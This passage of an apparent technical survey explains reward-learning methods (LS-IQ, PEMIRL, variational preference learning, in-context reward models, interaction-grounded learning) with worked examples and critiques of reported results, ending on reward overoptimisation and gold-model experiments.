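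Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, kept the square and dropped the distribution over rewards. They built on IQ-Learn, which learns Q-values directly and reads the reward off them. Its developers had derived a squared-reward penalty on expert data but found that training was more stable in practice if they also penalised the learner's data. Al-Hafez and colleagues explain why. With equal weight on both, the best reward for a pair that the expert visits with frequency d_E and the learner with frequency d_π is

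$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{d_E(s,a)-d_\pi(s,a)}{d_E(s,a)+d_\pi(s,a)}$$

where c is the weight of the penalty. This always lies between −1/c and 1/c. At c = ½, a pair that the expert visits three times as often as the learner gets a reward of 1, and one that it visits a thousand times as often gets just under 2. AIRL's log-odds for the same pairs, with an ideal discriminator, would be 1.1 and 6.9, and they have no upper limit.

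A bounded reward is easier to train on, but it can still be flat. If the expert and learner never visit the same state-action pairs, every pair the learner visits gets a reward of −2. The discriminator bottleneck avoids this by forcing the expert and learner encodings to overlap, whereas LS-IQ has to rely on Q-values to propagate the higher value of expert states back to the states that lead to them.

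Penalising the squared reward also pulls rewards towards zero, which can bias the policy. If each step has a reward of −2 and a terminated episode counts as zero from then on, a policy can improve its score by falling over immediately to end the episode. Al-Hafez and colleagues found that IQ-Learn mishandled such terminal states. LS-IQ uses the known bounds on its rewards to assign these states proper values, and they report its largest gains over earlier methods in tasks with terminal states.

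Other work changes different parts of these designs. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) keeps AIRL's split between a reward term and a shaping term, but bases the shaping term on empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. Jeon and colleagues replace AIRL's entropy bonus with other regularisers of the policy.

More recent papers build on AVRIL. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) applies the approach to language models and identifies a weakness in it, which is that the reward changes while the Q-network is learning from it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning keeps the reward fixed. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models uncertainty about the optimal Q-values as well as the rewards. It reports results competitive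 with both Bayesian and leading imitation methods, and uses the uncertainty about Q-values to choose which further demonstrations to request.

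## How can one model learn the reward functions of many people or tasks?

Suppose Ann always prefers the longer of two responses, Ben always prefers the shorter, and each supplies half of the comparisons. Their labels cancel, so the best single reward function gives every response the same reward. The model then predicts 50% for every comparison and has a log loss of 1 bit on each, even though neither person ever makes a mistake. If Ann supplies 70% of the data, the model predicts 70% for the longer response and always ranks it first, as Ann would, so it gets all of Ben's comparisons wrong.

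In principle, a context variable m lets one model learn many reward functions, because r(s,a,m) can favour length for Ann and brevity for Ben. But the data rarely include m, so the model has to infer it from behaviour, and training can produce a model that takes m as an input but doesn't use it.

### Why a model can ignore its context

An expert might go left in half of the demonstrations and right in the other half. A policy trained on these demonstrations by adversarial imitation could be given a coin flip, m, as an extra input. The discriminator only compares the policy's overall behaviour with the expert's, so a policy that ignores m and picks a side at random does as well as one that goes left for heads and right for tails.

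*InfoGAIL* (2017) breaks the tie by adding a bonus for the mutual information I((S,A);m). A second network predicts m from the behaviour, and the policy earns extra reward when the prediction is accurate. This bonus is the Barber-Agakov lower bound from earlier, and in the example it can reach 1 bit, the entropy of the coin. The method learns a policy that m can steer, but not a reward function that can be reused in a different environment.

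### Inferring a task from one demonstration

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) applied the bonus to IRL in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*. Their method, PEMIRL, starts from demonstrations of related tasks that are not labeled by task. It learns a reward f(s,a,m) and an inference network q(m|τ), which takes a whole trajectory τ of states and actions and outputs a distribution over m.

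Adversarial IRL alone could ignore m here too. If q's output does not depend on the demonstration, every value of m comes with the same mixture of tasks, and one averaged reward serves for all of them. PEMIRL therefore maximises I(τ;m) for the trajectories that the learned reward would produce, subject to two constraints:

$$\mathbb{E}_{m}\big[D_{KL}\big(p_E(\tau\mid m)\,\|\,p_f(\tau\mid m)\big)\big]=0$$

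$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_f}\big[D_{KL}\big(p_f(m\mid\tau)\,\|\,q(m\mid\tau)\big)\big]=0$$

Here p_E describes the expert's trajectories, and p_f describes those of a maximum-entropy policy optimal for f. The first constraint requires the reward to reproduce the expert's behaviour on each task separately. The second requires the inference network to correctly infer which m led to a given trajectory.

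To turn this into a loss, Yu and colleagues form the Lagrangian, which adds each constraint to the objective with a multiplier:

$$-I(\tau;m)+\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{m}\big[D_{KL}(p_E\,\|\,p_f)\big]+\lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_f}\big[D_{KL}(p_f\,\|\,q)\big]$$

The mutual information contains log p_f(m|τ), which nobody can compute. With both multipliers set to 1, the same term appears in the second constraint with the opposite sign and cancels. What remains, apart from the constant H(m), is to maximise

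$$-\mathbb{E}_{m}\big[D_{KL}\big(p_E(\tau\mid m)\,\|\,p_f(\tau\mid m)\big)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(m\mid\tau)\big]$$

The first term is the usual adversarial IRL objective and the second is the Barber-Agakov bonus. Because the multipliers are fixed, training trades the constraints off against the bonus instead of enforcing them strictly. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues scaled the bonus by 0.1. They describe this as adjusting λ₂, but algebraically it corresponds to increasing λ₁ to 10.

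In each round of training, the algorithm infers m from some demonstrations and runs the policy with that m held fixed. This labels each new trajectory with the m that produced it, so the algorithm can train q on these examples. The bonus also changes the reward function, raising f on trajectories from which q recovers m more easily than average. The algorithm then updates the discriminator and policy as in ordinary adversarial IRL, with m as an additional input.

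The derivation has a gap when the true distribution of tasks is unknown. The algorithm then draws m from q itself, so H(m) is not constant. If m is discrete, a network that assigned every demonstration the same value of m with certainty would raise log q to its maximum of zero, even though m would carry no information. Yu and colleagues initialise q from a network they have already trained for imitation, which probably keeps training away from this solution.

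After training, one demonstration of a new task is enough to infer m. Inserting that value into f gives a reward for the new task, and ordinary reinforcement learning can train a policy on that reward.

### Does the inferred reward survive a change of environment?

PEMIRL had no clear advantage in plain imitation of a new task. In a maze where the goal varied, its average return was −7.4, against −6.7 for imitation with an inferred context and −7.7 for a version of InfoGAIL adapted to this setting. Adversarial IRL without a context scored −18.2. The differences appeared when the experimenters moved the maze's barrier, or disabled two legs of the simulated ant, after the demonstration. The table gives average true returns.

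| Method | Maze with moved barrier | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy transferred directly | −28.6 | −27.9 |
| New policy, adversarial IRL reward | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| New policy, adapted InfoGAIL discriminator as reward | −29.7 | −38.7 |
| New policy, PEMIRL reward | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |

PEMIRL leads in both columns by far more than the spread between runs. The maze goals were new at test time, but the ant had only two tasks, walking forwards and backwards, so the ant column tests how well a method adapts to changed legs more than how well it adapts to new tasks.

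Removing the information bonus lowered the return in the altered maze from −14.1 to −39.2. This is strong evidence that the bonus matters, though from one environment. The score without it is even worse than that of adversarial IRL with no context variable. (The ablation gives −14.1 for the full method where the main results give −9.0, so comparisons between the two sets are rough.)

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables*, extended PEMIRL to large populations. In a mean field game, each agent responds to the population's distribution over states instead of to every other agent individually. The extension keeps the bonus and both constraints, but the population's distribution also depends on m, and the method estimates it from the demonstrations using q. They applied the method to taxi pricing and report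 a large increase in drivers' average profit on real passenger-demand data. Their motivating example is a city whose drivers have different preferences, but the model gives each value of m a separate population, so drivers of different types never compete for the same passengers.

### A latent variable for each user

With human preferences, a few comparisons can play the part of the demonstration. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, collect a set D of comparisons from the same person. An encoder turns D into a Gaussian distribution q(m|D), and the reward model scores responses with a draw of m as an extra input. Variational Preference Learning (VPL) maximises

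$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(s,a_w,m)-r(s,a_l,m)\big)\big]-\beta\,D_{KL}\big(q(m\mid D)\,\|\,p_0(m)\big)$$

The prior p₀ is a standard normal distribution. Averaged over people, the KL term is an upper bound on I(m;D), so VPL penalises information about a person's comparisons, whereas PEMIRL rewards information about m in the behaviour. VPL doesn't need such a bonus because its data are grouped by person. If m identifies Ann, it improves the prediction of her other choices, which the preference loss already rewards. The penalty also helps keep the values of m inferred from real users close to the prior, which matters because policy training draws m from the prior.

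Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users, because no large dataset of real people with divergent preferences existed. They built the users from UltraFeedback's separate quality scores. One user preferred the more helpful response, the other preferred the more honest one, and the researchers kept only the comparisons on which the two disagreed. An ordinary GPT-2 reward model predicted 49.8% of these correctly, much like the model in the Ann and Ben example, while VPL predicted 74.8%. With four types of user, who sometimes agreed, the ordinary model got 53.5% right and VPL got 61.5%. VPL still beat the baselines when a quarter of the answers used to infer m were wrong.

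These tests made it fairly easy to infer m. The comparisons used to infer each user's m came from a small fixed pool, much like a standard questionnaire, with 100 comparisons for GPT-2 and 16 for a larger Llama 2 model. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that inferring preferences from natural conversation remains to be done.

### What the bonus and the penalty each prevent

This example compares the two signs. The model infers m from two comparisons by either Ann or Ben, each about one of eight equally likely topics. The topics don't affect either person's preferences. All figures are in bits, and the objective is the information that helps predict a new comparison, minus β I(m;D).

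| What m stores | I(m;D) | Help with a new comparison | Objective at β = 0.1 | Objective at β = 2 | Bonus: I((S,A);m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Which person | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | −1 | 1 |
| The person and both topics | 7 | 1 | 0.3 | −13 | 1 |

The last column assumes that a policy trained on the reward writes long responses for Ann and short ones for Ben. The bonus rules out an empty m, but it gives the same score to an m that also records the topics. A light penalty removes the topics. Removing them matters most when the model is trained to predict the same comparisons that the encoder received, because m can then store the answers to those comparisons and be useless for new ones. A heavy penalty also removes the information about the person, so the model goes back to predicting 50%.

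In the example, m carries no information once β exceeds 1. This threshold is lower if people mostly agree. If Ann and Ben disagree on only one comparison in ten, knowing the person saves an average of 0.1 bits per prediction, so an m that carries no information is the best choice once β exceeds 0.1.

### Posterior collapse

When the encoder outputs the prior for every user, m carries no information and the model goes back to having a single reward. This is called *posterior collapse*, and it has long been known in variational autoencoders. Kim and Kim (2026) found it in VPL in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For two sizes of Llama 3 model, they measured the share of m's coordinates whose mean varied noticeably between users.

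| KL weight β | Two user types, 3B model | Two user types, 8B model | Four user types, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 88% | 91% | 0% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 14% | 91% | 0% |

An excessive penalty cannot fully explain the collapse, since with two user types both models collapsed at the smallest weight but not at the next one up. Kim and Kim suggest that the encoder has trouble compressing noisy, varied text, so m is unreliable early in training. Meanwhile, the reward model learns to rely on the prompt and response, which already predict many of the labels. Once the reward model ignores m, only the KL term still acts on the encoder, and even a tiny weight can pull the encoder to the prior. In their runs, the encoder carried some signal at first and later drifted to the prior.

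Active coordinates did not guarantee a useful m either. With two user types and β = 3 × 10⁻⁶, about 90% of the coordinates were active, yet VPL's accuracy was about 62%, within 0.2 points of an ordinary reward model's. Poddar and colleagues, by contrast, reported a gain of 25 points. The tests probably differed. A single reward cannot exceed 50% accuracy when two equally common user types always disagree, and the ordinary model reached about 62%, so Kim and Kim's comparisons seem to have included many on which one answer suited both types.

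Their remedy, SPL, swaps the winner and loser in all of a user's comparisons to create a fictitious user with opposite tastes. It trains the encoder to give the two users opposite means and the same variance, which an encoder that ignores its input cannot do. SPL also reshapes the Gaussian into a more flexible distribution, treating features that reverse under the swap separately from those that do not. Finally, it uses m to rescale the features from which the reward model computes its score.

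With four user types, SPL raised accuracy from 57.0% to 61.6% on the smaller model and from 57.1% to 62.2% on the larger one, with no collapse at any weight tested. The flexible distribution contributed most. On the larger model, accuracy was 59.1% with the flexible distribution alone, 62.1% with either of the other two parts added, and 62.2% with both. With two user types, the whole method raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

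### Reading the comparisons in context

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, do without an m for each person. Their reward model, ICRM, reads N example comparisons in its prompt and then scores a new response in their light. Its latent variable is φ, the probability that the preferred response in a new pair wins. The model outputs a Beta distribution over φ with mean μ and concentration k. The mean is the Bradley-Terry probability from the two scores, and k comes from a separate confidence output. Training minimises

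$$-\mathbb{E}[\log\varphi]+\beta\,D_{KL}\big(\text{Beta}(\mu k,(1-\mu)k)\,\|\,\text{Beta}(1,1)\big)$$

where Beta(1,1) is uniform between 0 and 1. The KL term limits how firmly the model commits to an answer, not what it records about a person. Hong and colleagues prove that, for a single comparison, the best μ is (1+1/β)/(2+1/β). At β = 0.1 that is 92%, or a score gap of 2.4, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss always favours a larger gap.

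Given enough example comparisons, the model followed reversed preferences, such as favouring the more harmful answer, with up to 89% accuracy. Its advantage over an ordinary reward model is mostly this adaptability. On RM-Bench, its accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, but an ordinary reward model reached 70.2% without any examples.

The ablation compares three versions of ICRM with a Bradley-Terry model that is given the same examples. In the weighted version, β shrinks in proportion to 1/N. *Calibration error* is the gap between the fraction of examples that were deliberately flipped and the fraction of new decisions that follow the flipped preference. *Hypervolume* is the area under the best attainable trade-offs between two objectives, with a maximum of 1. The calibration figures all come from the SafeRLHF dataset; for RM-Bench the ablation reports only hypervolume.

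| Version | Calibration error, N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 32 | Hypervolume, SafeRLHF, N = 32 | Hypervolume, RM-Bench, N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry with examples | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| ICRM, no KL | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| ICRM, fixed KL (β = 0.1) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| ICRM, weighted KL | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The Beta distribution without the KL term did not consistently help. Adding the term helped at every N, and the weighted version was better than the fixed one only with more examples. A model that followed the flipped preference half the time, whatever the examples showed, would have a calibration error of about 0.27 over the eleven fractions that Hong and colleagues use, and the two versions without a KL term have errors close to that. In ICRM, the penalty therefore made the model more responsive to context.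 A likely reason is that it keeps the score gaps learned in training small enough for a few examples to reverse them.

A user would not always want a low calibration error. If three of Ann's ten examples contain mistakes, a sensible model should conclude that she likes long answers and favour them every time. A model that always followed the majority of the examples would have a calibration error of about 0.18, worse than either KL version at N = 16. The measure suits examples that represent a population whose disagreements the model should reproduce, and is less suitable for judging how well a model has understood one person.

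## How can a reward be recovered when it is never observed or labelled?

The methods so far assume that the learner knows what the feedback means. A vote for one response means that the person prefers it, and a demonstration comes from an expert. In *interaction-grounded learning* (IGL), the learner doesn't know what the feedback means. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) proposed this setting for cases such as a smart speaker whose owner shows annoyance in an idiosyncratic way, or a prosthetic arm that responds to brain signals. The learner sees a context S, takes an action A and observes a reaction Y. The true reward R\* is either 0 or 1, but the learner never sees it, not even in a few labelled examples.

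No algorithm can recover such a reward without further assumptions. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a reaction that only repeats the context and action. Someone who knew the reward function could compute the reward from that reaction, but every reward function would produce the same data.

IGL therefore assumes that Y depends on (S,A) only through R\*, so I(Y;S,A|R\*) = 0. Under this assumption, the speaker's owner sighs the same way at every bad answer, whatever the question. In the standard test, the learner guesses which digit a handwritten image shows. The reaction is another handwritten image, a 1 if the guess was right and a 0 if it was wrong, and the learner isn't told what either image means.

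### Grounding reactions in a bad policy

Xie and colleagues' 2021 method, E2G, trains a policy π together with a *reward decoder* ψ(Y), which turns a reaction into an estimated probability that the reward was 1. It looks for the pair that maximises the gap in decoded reward between π and random guessing. Write V(π) for the true average reward of π. Under the independence assumption, the gap equals

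$$\big(V(\pi)-V(\pi_{rand})\big)\cdot\big(\mathbb{E}[\psi\mid R^*=1]-\mathbb{E}[\psi\mid R^*=0]\big)$$

because a policy can change how often people react to a success, but not what that reaction looks like.

A perfect policy and decoder score (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9 on the digits. A policy that is always wrong, paired with a decoder that treats zeros as success, scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1. The second pair scores lower only because random guesses are usually wrong. With two possible answers instead of ten, both pairs would score 0.5, and the learner could not choose between them.

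Sorting the reactions into two clusters and finding out later which one is good works when the reactions are ones and zeros, but Xie and colleagues construct ten environments in which it can't work in general. In environment i, a right guess produces an image of digit i and a wrong guess produces one of the other nine digits at random. When the learner guesses at random, every digit makes up 10% of the reactions in every environment, so the reactions alone cannot identify the environment. The relation between Y and (S,A) does identify it, since digit i appears exactly when the guess matches the picture.

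E2G, trained on 60,000 random guesses, learned a policy that was right 82.2% of the time. A learner that saw the true reward for each guess reached 85.6%, and one with full labels reached 90.6%. E2G's results depended on the starting parameters, and some runs could learn a reward with success and failure swapped. Xie and colleagues restarted runs whose objective stayed low, and flipped any decoder that rated most random guesses as successes.

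### A penalty and a bonus together

They also suggested that variational estimates of mutual information might help when reactions depend on more than the reward. Hu and colleagues followed a related idea in VI-IGL (Variational Information-based IGL), which learns the decoder first and the policy afterwards. The decoder can read the context, the action and the reaction, and the decoded reward R is 1 with probability ψ(S,A,Y). Training minimises

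$$I(Y;S,A\mid R)-\beta\, I(S,A;R)$$

The first term penalizes violations of the independence assumption, and the second gives a bonus for the information R carries about (S,A).

To see why the penalty may not be enough, expand I(Y;S,A,R) with the chain rule in two different orders and rearrange:

$$I(Y;S,A\mid R)=I(Y;S,A)+I(Y;R\mid S,A)-I(Y;R)$$

The decoder cannot change I(Y;S,A). It can lower the penalty by raising I(Y;R), which means making R follow the reaction closely. Hu and colleagues warn that this can include following the reaction's noise. The middle term penalizes noise in R, but this may only cancel the gain from a higher I(Y;R).

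The prime-number example from the first section shows this. The user asks whether a number, either 7 or 8, is prime, the answer is "yes" or "no" at random, and the reaction Y records whether the answer is correct, with a 10% error rate. Information is measured in bits.

| Decoded reward R | Penalty I(Y;S,A∣R) | Bonus I(S,A;R) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 0.531 | 0 |
| A copy of the record, errors included | 0 | 0.531 |
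| Which question the user asked | 0.531 | 1 |
| Whether the answer is correct | 0 | 1 |

A decoder that copies the record scores the same as the true reward under the penalty alone. The bonus, H(R) − H(R|S,A), separates them because it favours a decoder that gives the same (S,A) pair the same reward every time, which a copy of a noisy record doesn't do. The bonus alone would not be enough either, because it is just as large when R encodes which question the user asked.

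### Training the decoder

Both terms involve images, so Hu and colleagues estimate them with critics, the networks described earlier that score real samples against shuffled ones. Critic G estimates the penalty and critic T the bonus:

$$\min_{\psi}\,\max_{G}\,\min_{T}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{p(s,a,y,r)}[G]-\mathbb{E}_{p(y\mid r)\,p(s,a,r)}\big[e^{G}\big]-\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{p(s,a,r)}[T]-\mathbb{E}_{p(s,a)\,p(r)}\big[e^{T}\big]\Big)\Big\}$$

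The problem has three levels because the decoder lowers the whole expression while each critic raises its own estimate. For T that means a minimum, since a minus sign stands in front of its bracket. (At its best, each critic's expression equals the mutual information minus 1. The missing constant changes neither the best critics nor the best decoder.)

The algorithm works from a fixed set of records (s,a,y) that a random policy collected. It repeats these steps:

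1. Take a batch of 600 records and draw about five decoded rewards for each from the decoder's probability.
2. Make shuffled data for the critics. For G, exchange reactions between records with the same decoded reward. For T, exchange decoded rewards between any records.
3. Adjust each critic to raise its estimate.
4. Adjust the decoder to lower the estimated penalty minus β times the estimated bonus.

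In practice, training alternates between the critics and the decoder, with half of the training for each. An ordinary contextual-bandit method, which is reinforcement learning with single-step episodes, then trains a policy on the decoded rewards.

Swapping the labels 0 and 1 doesn't change the mutual information, so a decoder ψ and its flipped version 1 − ψ can be equally good solutions. Before training the policy, Hu and colleagues choose the one that gives the random policy an average decoded reward below 0.5. As with E2G, this works only if random guesses are usually wrong.

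### How much does the guarantee guarantee?

Hu and colleagues prove that the bonus does limited harm to the independence they want. Suppose that the assumption holds for the true reward and that some available decoder achieves exact conditional independence. That decoder's objective is then −β I(Y;R\*) or lower. The best decoder must do at least as well, and its bonus cannot exceed log 2 because R is binary, so

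$$I(Y;S,A\mid R)\le\beta\big(\log 2-I(Y;R^*)\big)$$

This bound constrains the decoder when β is small, but the experiments mostly use β = 10. With random guesses among ten digits and noiseless reactions, I(Y;R\*) is the entropy of a 10% event, 0.325 nats, and the bound comes to 3.68 nats. By the chain-rule identity, any decoder's penalty is at most 0.325 + 0.693 = 1.02 nats, so the bound doesn't rule out any decoder. A decoder that always returns the same reward has a penalty of 0.325 nats, and the bound guarantees a lower penalty than that only if β is below 0.88.

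The proof is loose, and the objective can also favour a useless reward over the true one. For example, a decoder could set R to 1 whenever the picture shows an even digit, ignoring both the guess and the reaction. Its penalty is 0.325 nats and its bonus is 0.693, so at β = 10 its objective is −6.61. The true reward has no penalty, but its bonus is only 0.325, which gives −3.25. Since training minimises the objective, it favours the useless decoder. That decoder has the larger bonus because half of all digits are even while only a tenth of random guesses are right, and a more balanced R can carry more information. A policy trained on its reward would learn nothing, because the guess doesn't affect the reward.

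Restricting the decoder to the reaction removes this danger, since Y does not show which digit was in the picture. It also changes the role of β. When R depends only on Y, the chain rule gives I(Y;S,A|R) = I(Y;S,A) − I(S,A;R), and the whole objective becomes

$$I(Y;S,A)-(1+\beta)\,I(S,A;R)$$

The penalty and the bonus are now the same quantity, apart from a constant, so the ranking of decoders is the same for every β, including zero. Hu and colleagues prove that if exact conditional independence is achievable, every optimal decoder achieves it.

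Restricting the decoder to Y also helped in their experiment. With noiseless reactions and β = 10, policies reached 81.6% accuracy when the decoder read only Y, compared with 62.5% when it read the context, action and reaction.

Hu and colleagues also prove that the error in the estimated objective shrinks with the square root of the number of records. The constant depends on how many different reactions the networks can distinguish, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it can be prohibitively large for deep networks.

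### Guessing digits from noisy reactions

The main test repeats the digit task with 60,000 random guesses and 16 trials per setting. Without noise, VI-IGL reached 55.7% at β = 0 and 81.6% at β = 10, while E2G reached 82.2%. Hu and colleagues then replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of the reactions with misleading ones. In the mildest case, the replacement was a letter, "t" after a right guess and "f" after a wrong one. In the other cases, it was a digit computed from whether the guess was right and from the guess itself, the digit in the picture, or both.

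Each cell below gives VI-IGL's per cent accuracy at β = 0, then at β = 10, with E2G's in brackets.

| What the replacement depends on, besides correctness | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (letters) | 60.6 → 71.0 (25.0) | 54.6 → 68.8 (18.5) | 56.9 → 57.8 (16.8) |
| The guess | 64.8 → 73.6 (21.6) | 43.9 → 64.1 (15.1) | 33.6 → 42.8 (16.4) |
| The picture | 52.4 → 72.1 (15.4) | 49.0 → 62.7 (21.0) | 50.5 → 51.4 (24.6) |
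| Both | 63.4 → 65.2 (20.6) | 57.6 → 62.8 (17.2) | 50.6 → 50.3 (18.5) |

VI-IGL beats E2G by a wide margin in every noisy setting, but E2G's results are odd. Hu and colleagues attribute E2G's failure to noise making the reactions to right and wrong guesses hard to separate, since a wrong guess can now also produce an image of a 1. But at 10% picture-dependent noise, only about 1% of wrong guesses produce a 1, compared with 91% of right guesses, so the reactions are still easy to separate. E2G's accuracy under this kind of noise also rises as the noise increases, from 15.4% to 24.6%. Both facts suggest a failure of training, not of the method's assumptions. The noiseless E2G result also matches the one Xie and colleagues published in 2021, including the spread between trials, so it may come from their implementation and not from a new run. I(S,A;R) may be a better target than E2G's gap in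 decoded reward, but this comparison is weak evidence for that.

The effect of β is also not what the noise argument predicts. Going from 0 to 10 adds 26 points of accuracy without noise. Averaged over the four kinds of noise, it adds 10 points at the 10% level, 13 at 20% and only 3 at 30%, where three of the four differences are below one point. If the bonus worked mainly by protecting the decoder from noise, one would expect it to matter least when there is none. (Accuracy typically varied by 15 to 25 points between trials, so many of the smaller gaps could be chance.)

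The decoders in these tests appear to have taken only the reaction as input. If so, the exact objective has the same optimum at β = 0 and β = 10, and the gain must come from estimation and training. One likely reason is that the decoder and critic G are trained against each other, so the decoder can lower the estimated penalty by exploiting G's errors. The decoder and critic T are both trained to raise the estimated bonus, which should be more stable. The spread between noiseless trials fits this, falling from 27.3 points at β = 0 to 7.9 at β = 10. Such decoders could be trained by maximising the bonus alone, which would need only one critic, but Hu and colleagues don't report trying that. They acknowledge the large variance and suspect that it comes from training several networks jointly.

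Without noise, using the KL divergence in both terms worked better than replacing it with the Pearson χ² version in one or both. At the 10% noise level, the best choice depended on the kind of noise, and the differences were mostly smaller than the spread between trials.

### When reactions depend on more than the reward

The independence assumption fails in many of the applications that motivated IGL. If a screen shows a number and a brain scanner records the viewer's reaction, the recording will reflect the number as well as the viewer's approval. In 2022, Xie and colleagues considered a case where the reaction is the guess plus the reward, modulo 10. With E2G's objective, a perfect policy scores zero with any decoder, whereas always guessing 1 scores 0.8 with a decoder that rewards ones. VI-IGL would do no better with a decoder that takes only Y as input, because its objective could give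 a large bonus to an R that follows the guess.

One solution is to decode each action separately, assuming only that the reaction Y is independent of the context once the action and the reward are known. For each action, a predictor that reads the context and a decoder that reads the reaction are trained so that their outputs agree on real pairs and disagree on shuffled ones, which amounts to maximising the covariance between the outputs. The decoder for any action could still swap success and failure, so each action requires a baseline policy whose success rate with that action is known to be clearly below or clearly above one half.

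People also react differently to the same things. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2022) lets the reaction depend on the user and applies this to recommender systems, in simulations and on production data. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gave the first algorithms for this case that are proven to have an average shortfall against the best policy that goes to zero.

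Their method has no mutual-information term. The learner first acts at random and trains a model to infer its own action from the context and the reaction. In the digit task, a reaction to success is consistent with only one action, which has probability 1, while a reaction to failure is consistent with nine, which have probability 1/9 each. A high probability for the action actually taken therefore indicates a reward of 1. This resolves the mirror-image problem for each context separately, provided that fewer than half of the actions succeed on average and at least one succeeds often enough. Zhang and colleagues convert the probability to a reward with a ramp instead of a sharp threshold, because with a threshold a tiny error in the estimated probability could flip the reward.

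Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, extended interaction-grounded learning to tasks with several steps and one reaction at the end, as in a conversation. In their synthetic test, the reaction equalled the reward in 70% of contexts and was its opposite in the other 30%. A decoder that read only the reaction would have trained the policy to choose the worst actions in that 30%. Their algorithm averaged a reward of about 0.7 out of a possible 0.729. On two-turn restaurant and cinema bookings it reached 0.95 out of 1, though a language model had written the incorrect options to choose from. The designer must also specify the reward for dead ends, where every action does equally well, because reactions there don't show which action is better.

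For language models, *implicit feedback* such as copying a response is a more familiar kind of reaction. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) assumes that a user copies a response only if they like it and also bother to act. A copy therefore clearly means that the user liked the response, unlike a reaction in IGL, whose meaning is unclear, but the absence of a copy is ambiguous. If users like half of all responses and copy a fifth of the ones they like, a reward model that treated every uncopied response as bad would be wrong about 44% of them.

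## Do information penalties make the trained policy more stable?

People who call a training method stable may mean any of four things. The first is that runs with different random seeds give similar results. Hu and colleagues measured this for VI-IGL, whose noiseless trials varied much less with a larger β. The second is that the learning curve is smooth, without crashes or long oscillations. The third is that the policy resists reward overoptimisation, so that true quality does not fall while the learned reward keeps rising. The fourth is that the policy, or a new one trained on the same reward, still works when the environment changes, which the experiments with altered mazes tested.

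A policy can have some of these properties without the others. Its learned reward can rise smoothly, and identically for every seed, while its answers get steadily worse. If a penalty is so heavy that every response gets the same score, the policy has nothing to learn from, so it remains stable but doesn't improve. A claim about stability therefore needs to be accompanied by a measure of performance.

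### Rewards from a discriminator that is still learning

In adversarial imitation, the reward comes from a discriminator network that trains alongside the policy. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examines why this tends to be unstable. An undertrained discriminator gives noisy rewards, which impede the policy's learning, and a poor policy gives the discriminator poor data to learn from.

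For example, suppose a policy chooses where in a picture to look, and a discriminator q(m|τ) uses what the policy has seen, τ, to guess which of ten equally likely objects m is in the picture. The usual reward is log q(m|τ) − log p(m). On average this is the Barber-Agakov lower bound on I(τ;m), so it is a bonus. The paper replaces it with a reward derived from the χ² version of mutual information:

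$$I_{\chi^2}(\tau;m)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{p(m\mid\tau)}{p(m)}\right]-1$$

With M equally likely objects, this equals M times the average of p(m|τ) − 1/M. Replacing the true probability with the discriminator's estimate gives the reward q(m|τ) − 1/M, which is linear in q.

The linear reward is much less sensitive than the logarithmic one to errors at low probabilities. Suppose the policy has seen nothing useful, so the correct probability is 0.1, but the untrained discriminator wavers between 0.01 and 0.19. The logarithmic reward then swings between −2.30 and +0.64 and averages −0.83, when it should be zero. The linear reward swings between −0.09 and +0.09 and averages zero. A confident correct guess, with q = 0.9, gets a reward of 2.20 on the logarithmic scale and 0.80 on the linear one. Relative to that reward, the linear version's noise is about six times smaller.

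In the paper's experiments, a clipped form of the linear reward made training more stable in several kinds of task, and the policies learned faster and performed better than the baselines. This is evidence about learning curves. A drawback of the linear reward is that it does not depend on how success is distributed across pictures. A policy that leaves the discriminator at 50% for every picture gets the same reward as one that brings it to 100% for half of them and 0% for the rest. With a logarithmic reward, the penalty for the second policy is unbounded. χ² is not a general solution to instability either, because the ordinary KL version worked better in noiseless VI-IGL.

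### A simulated human

InfoRM's reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, so the danger is overoptimisation rather than an unstable discriminator. Overoptimisation is hard to observe because nobody has a measurement of true quality. In 2024, Miao and colleagues therefore used a larger reward model, the *gold model*, in place of the human.

The gold model was built on Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, and trained on 20,000 comparisons. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model wrote two answers to each of the same 20,000 instructions, and the gold model ranked them. The learned reward models, which had between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, were trained only on these rankings. PPO then trained a policy on each learned reward, and the gold model scored the policy during training.

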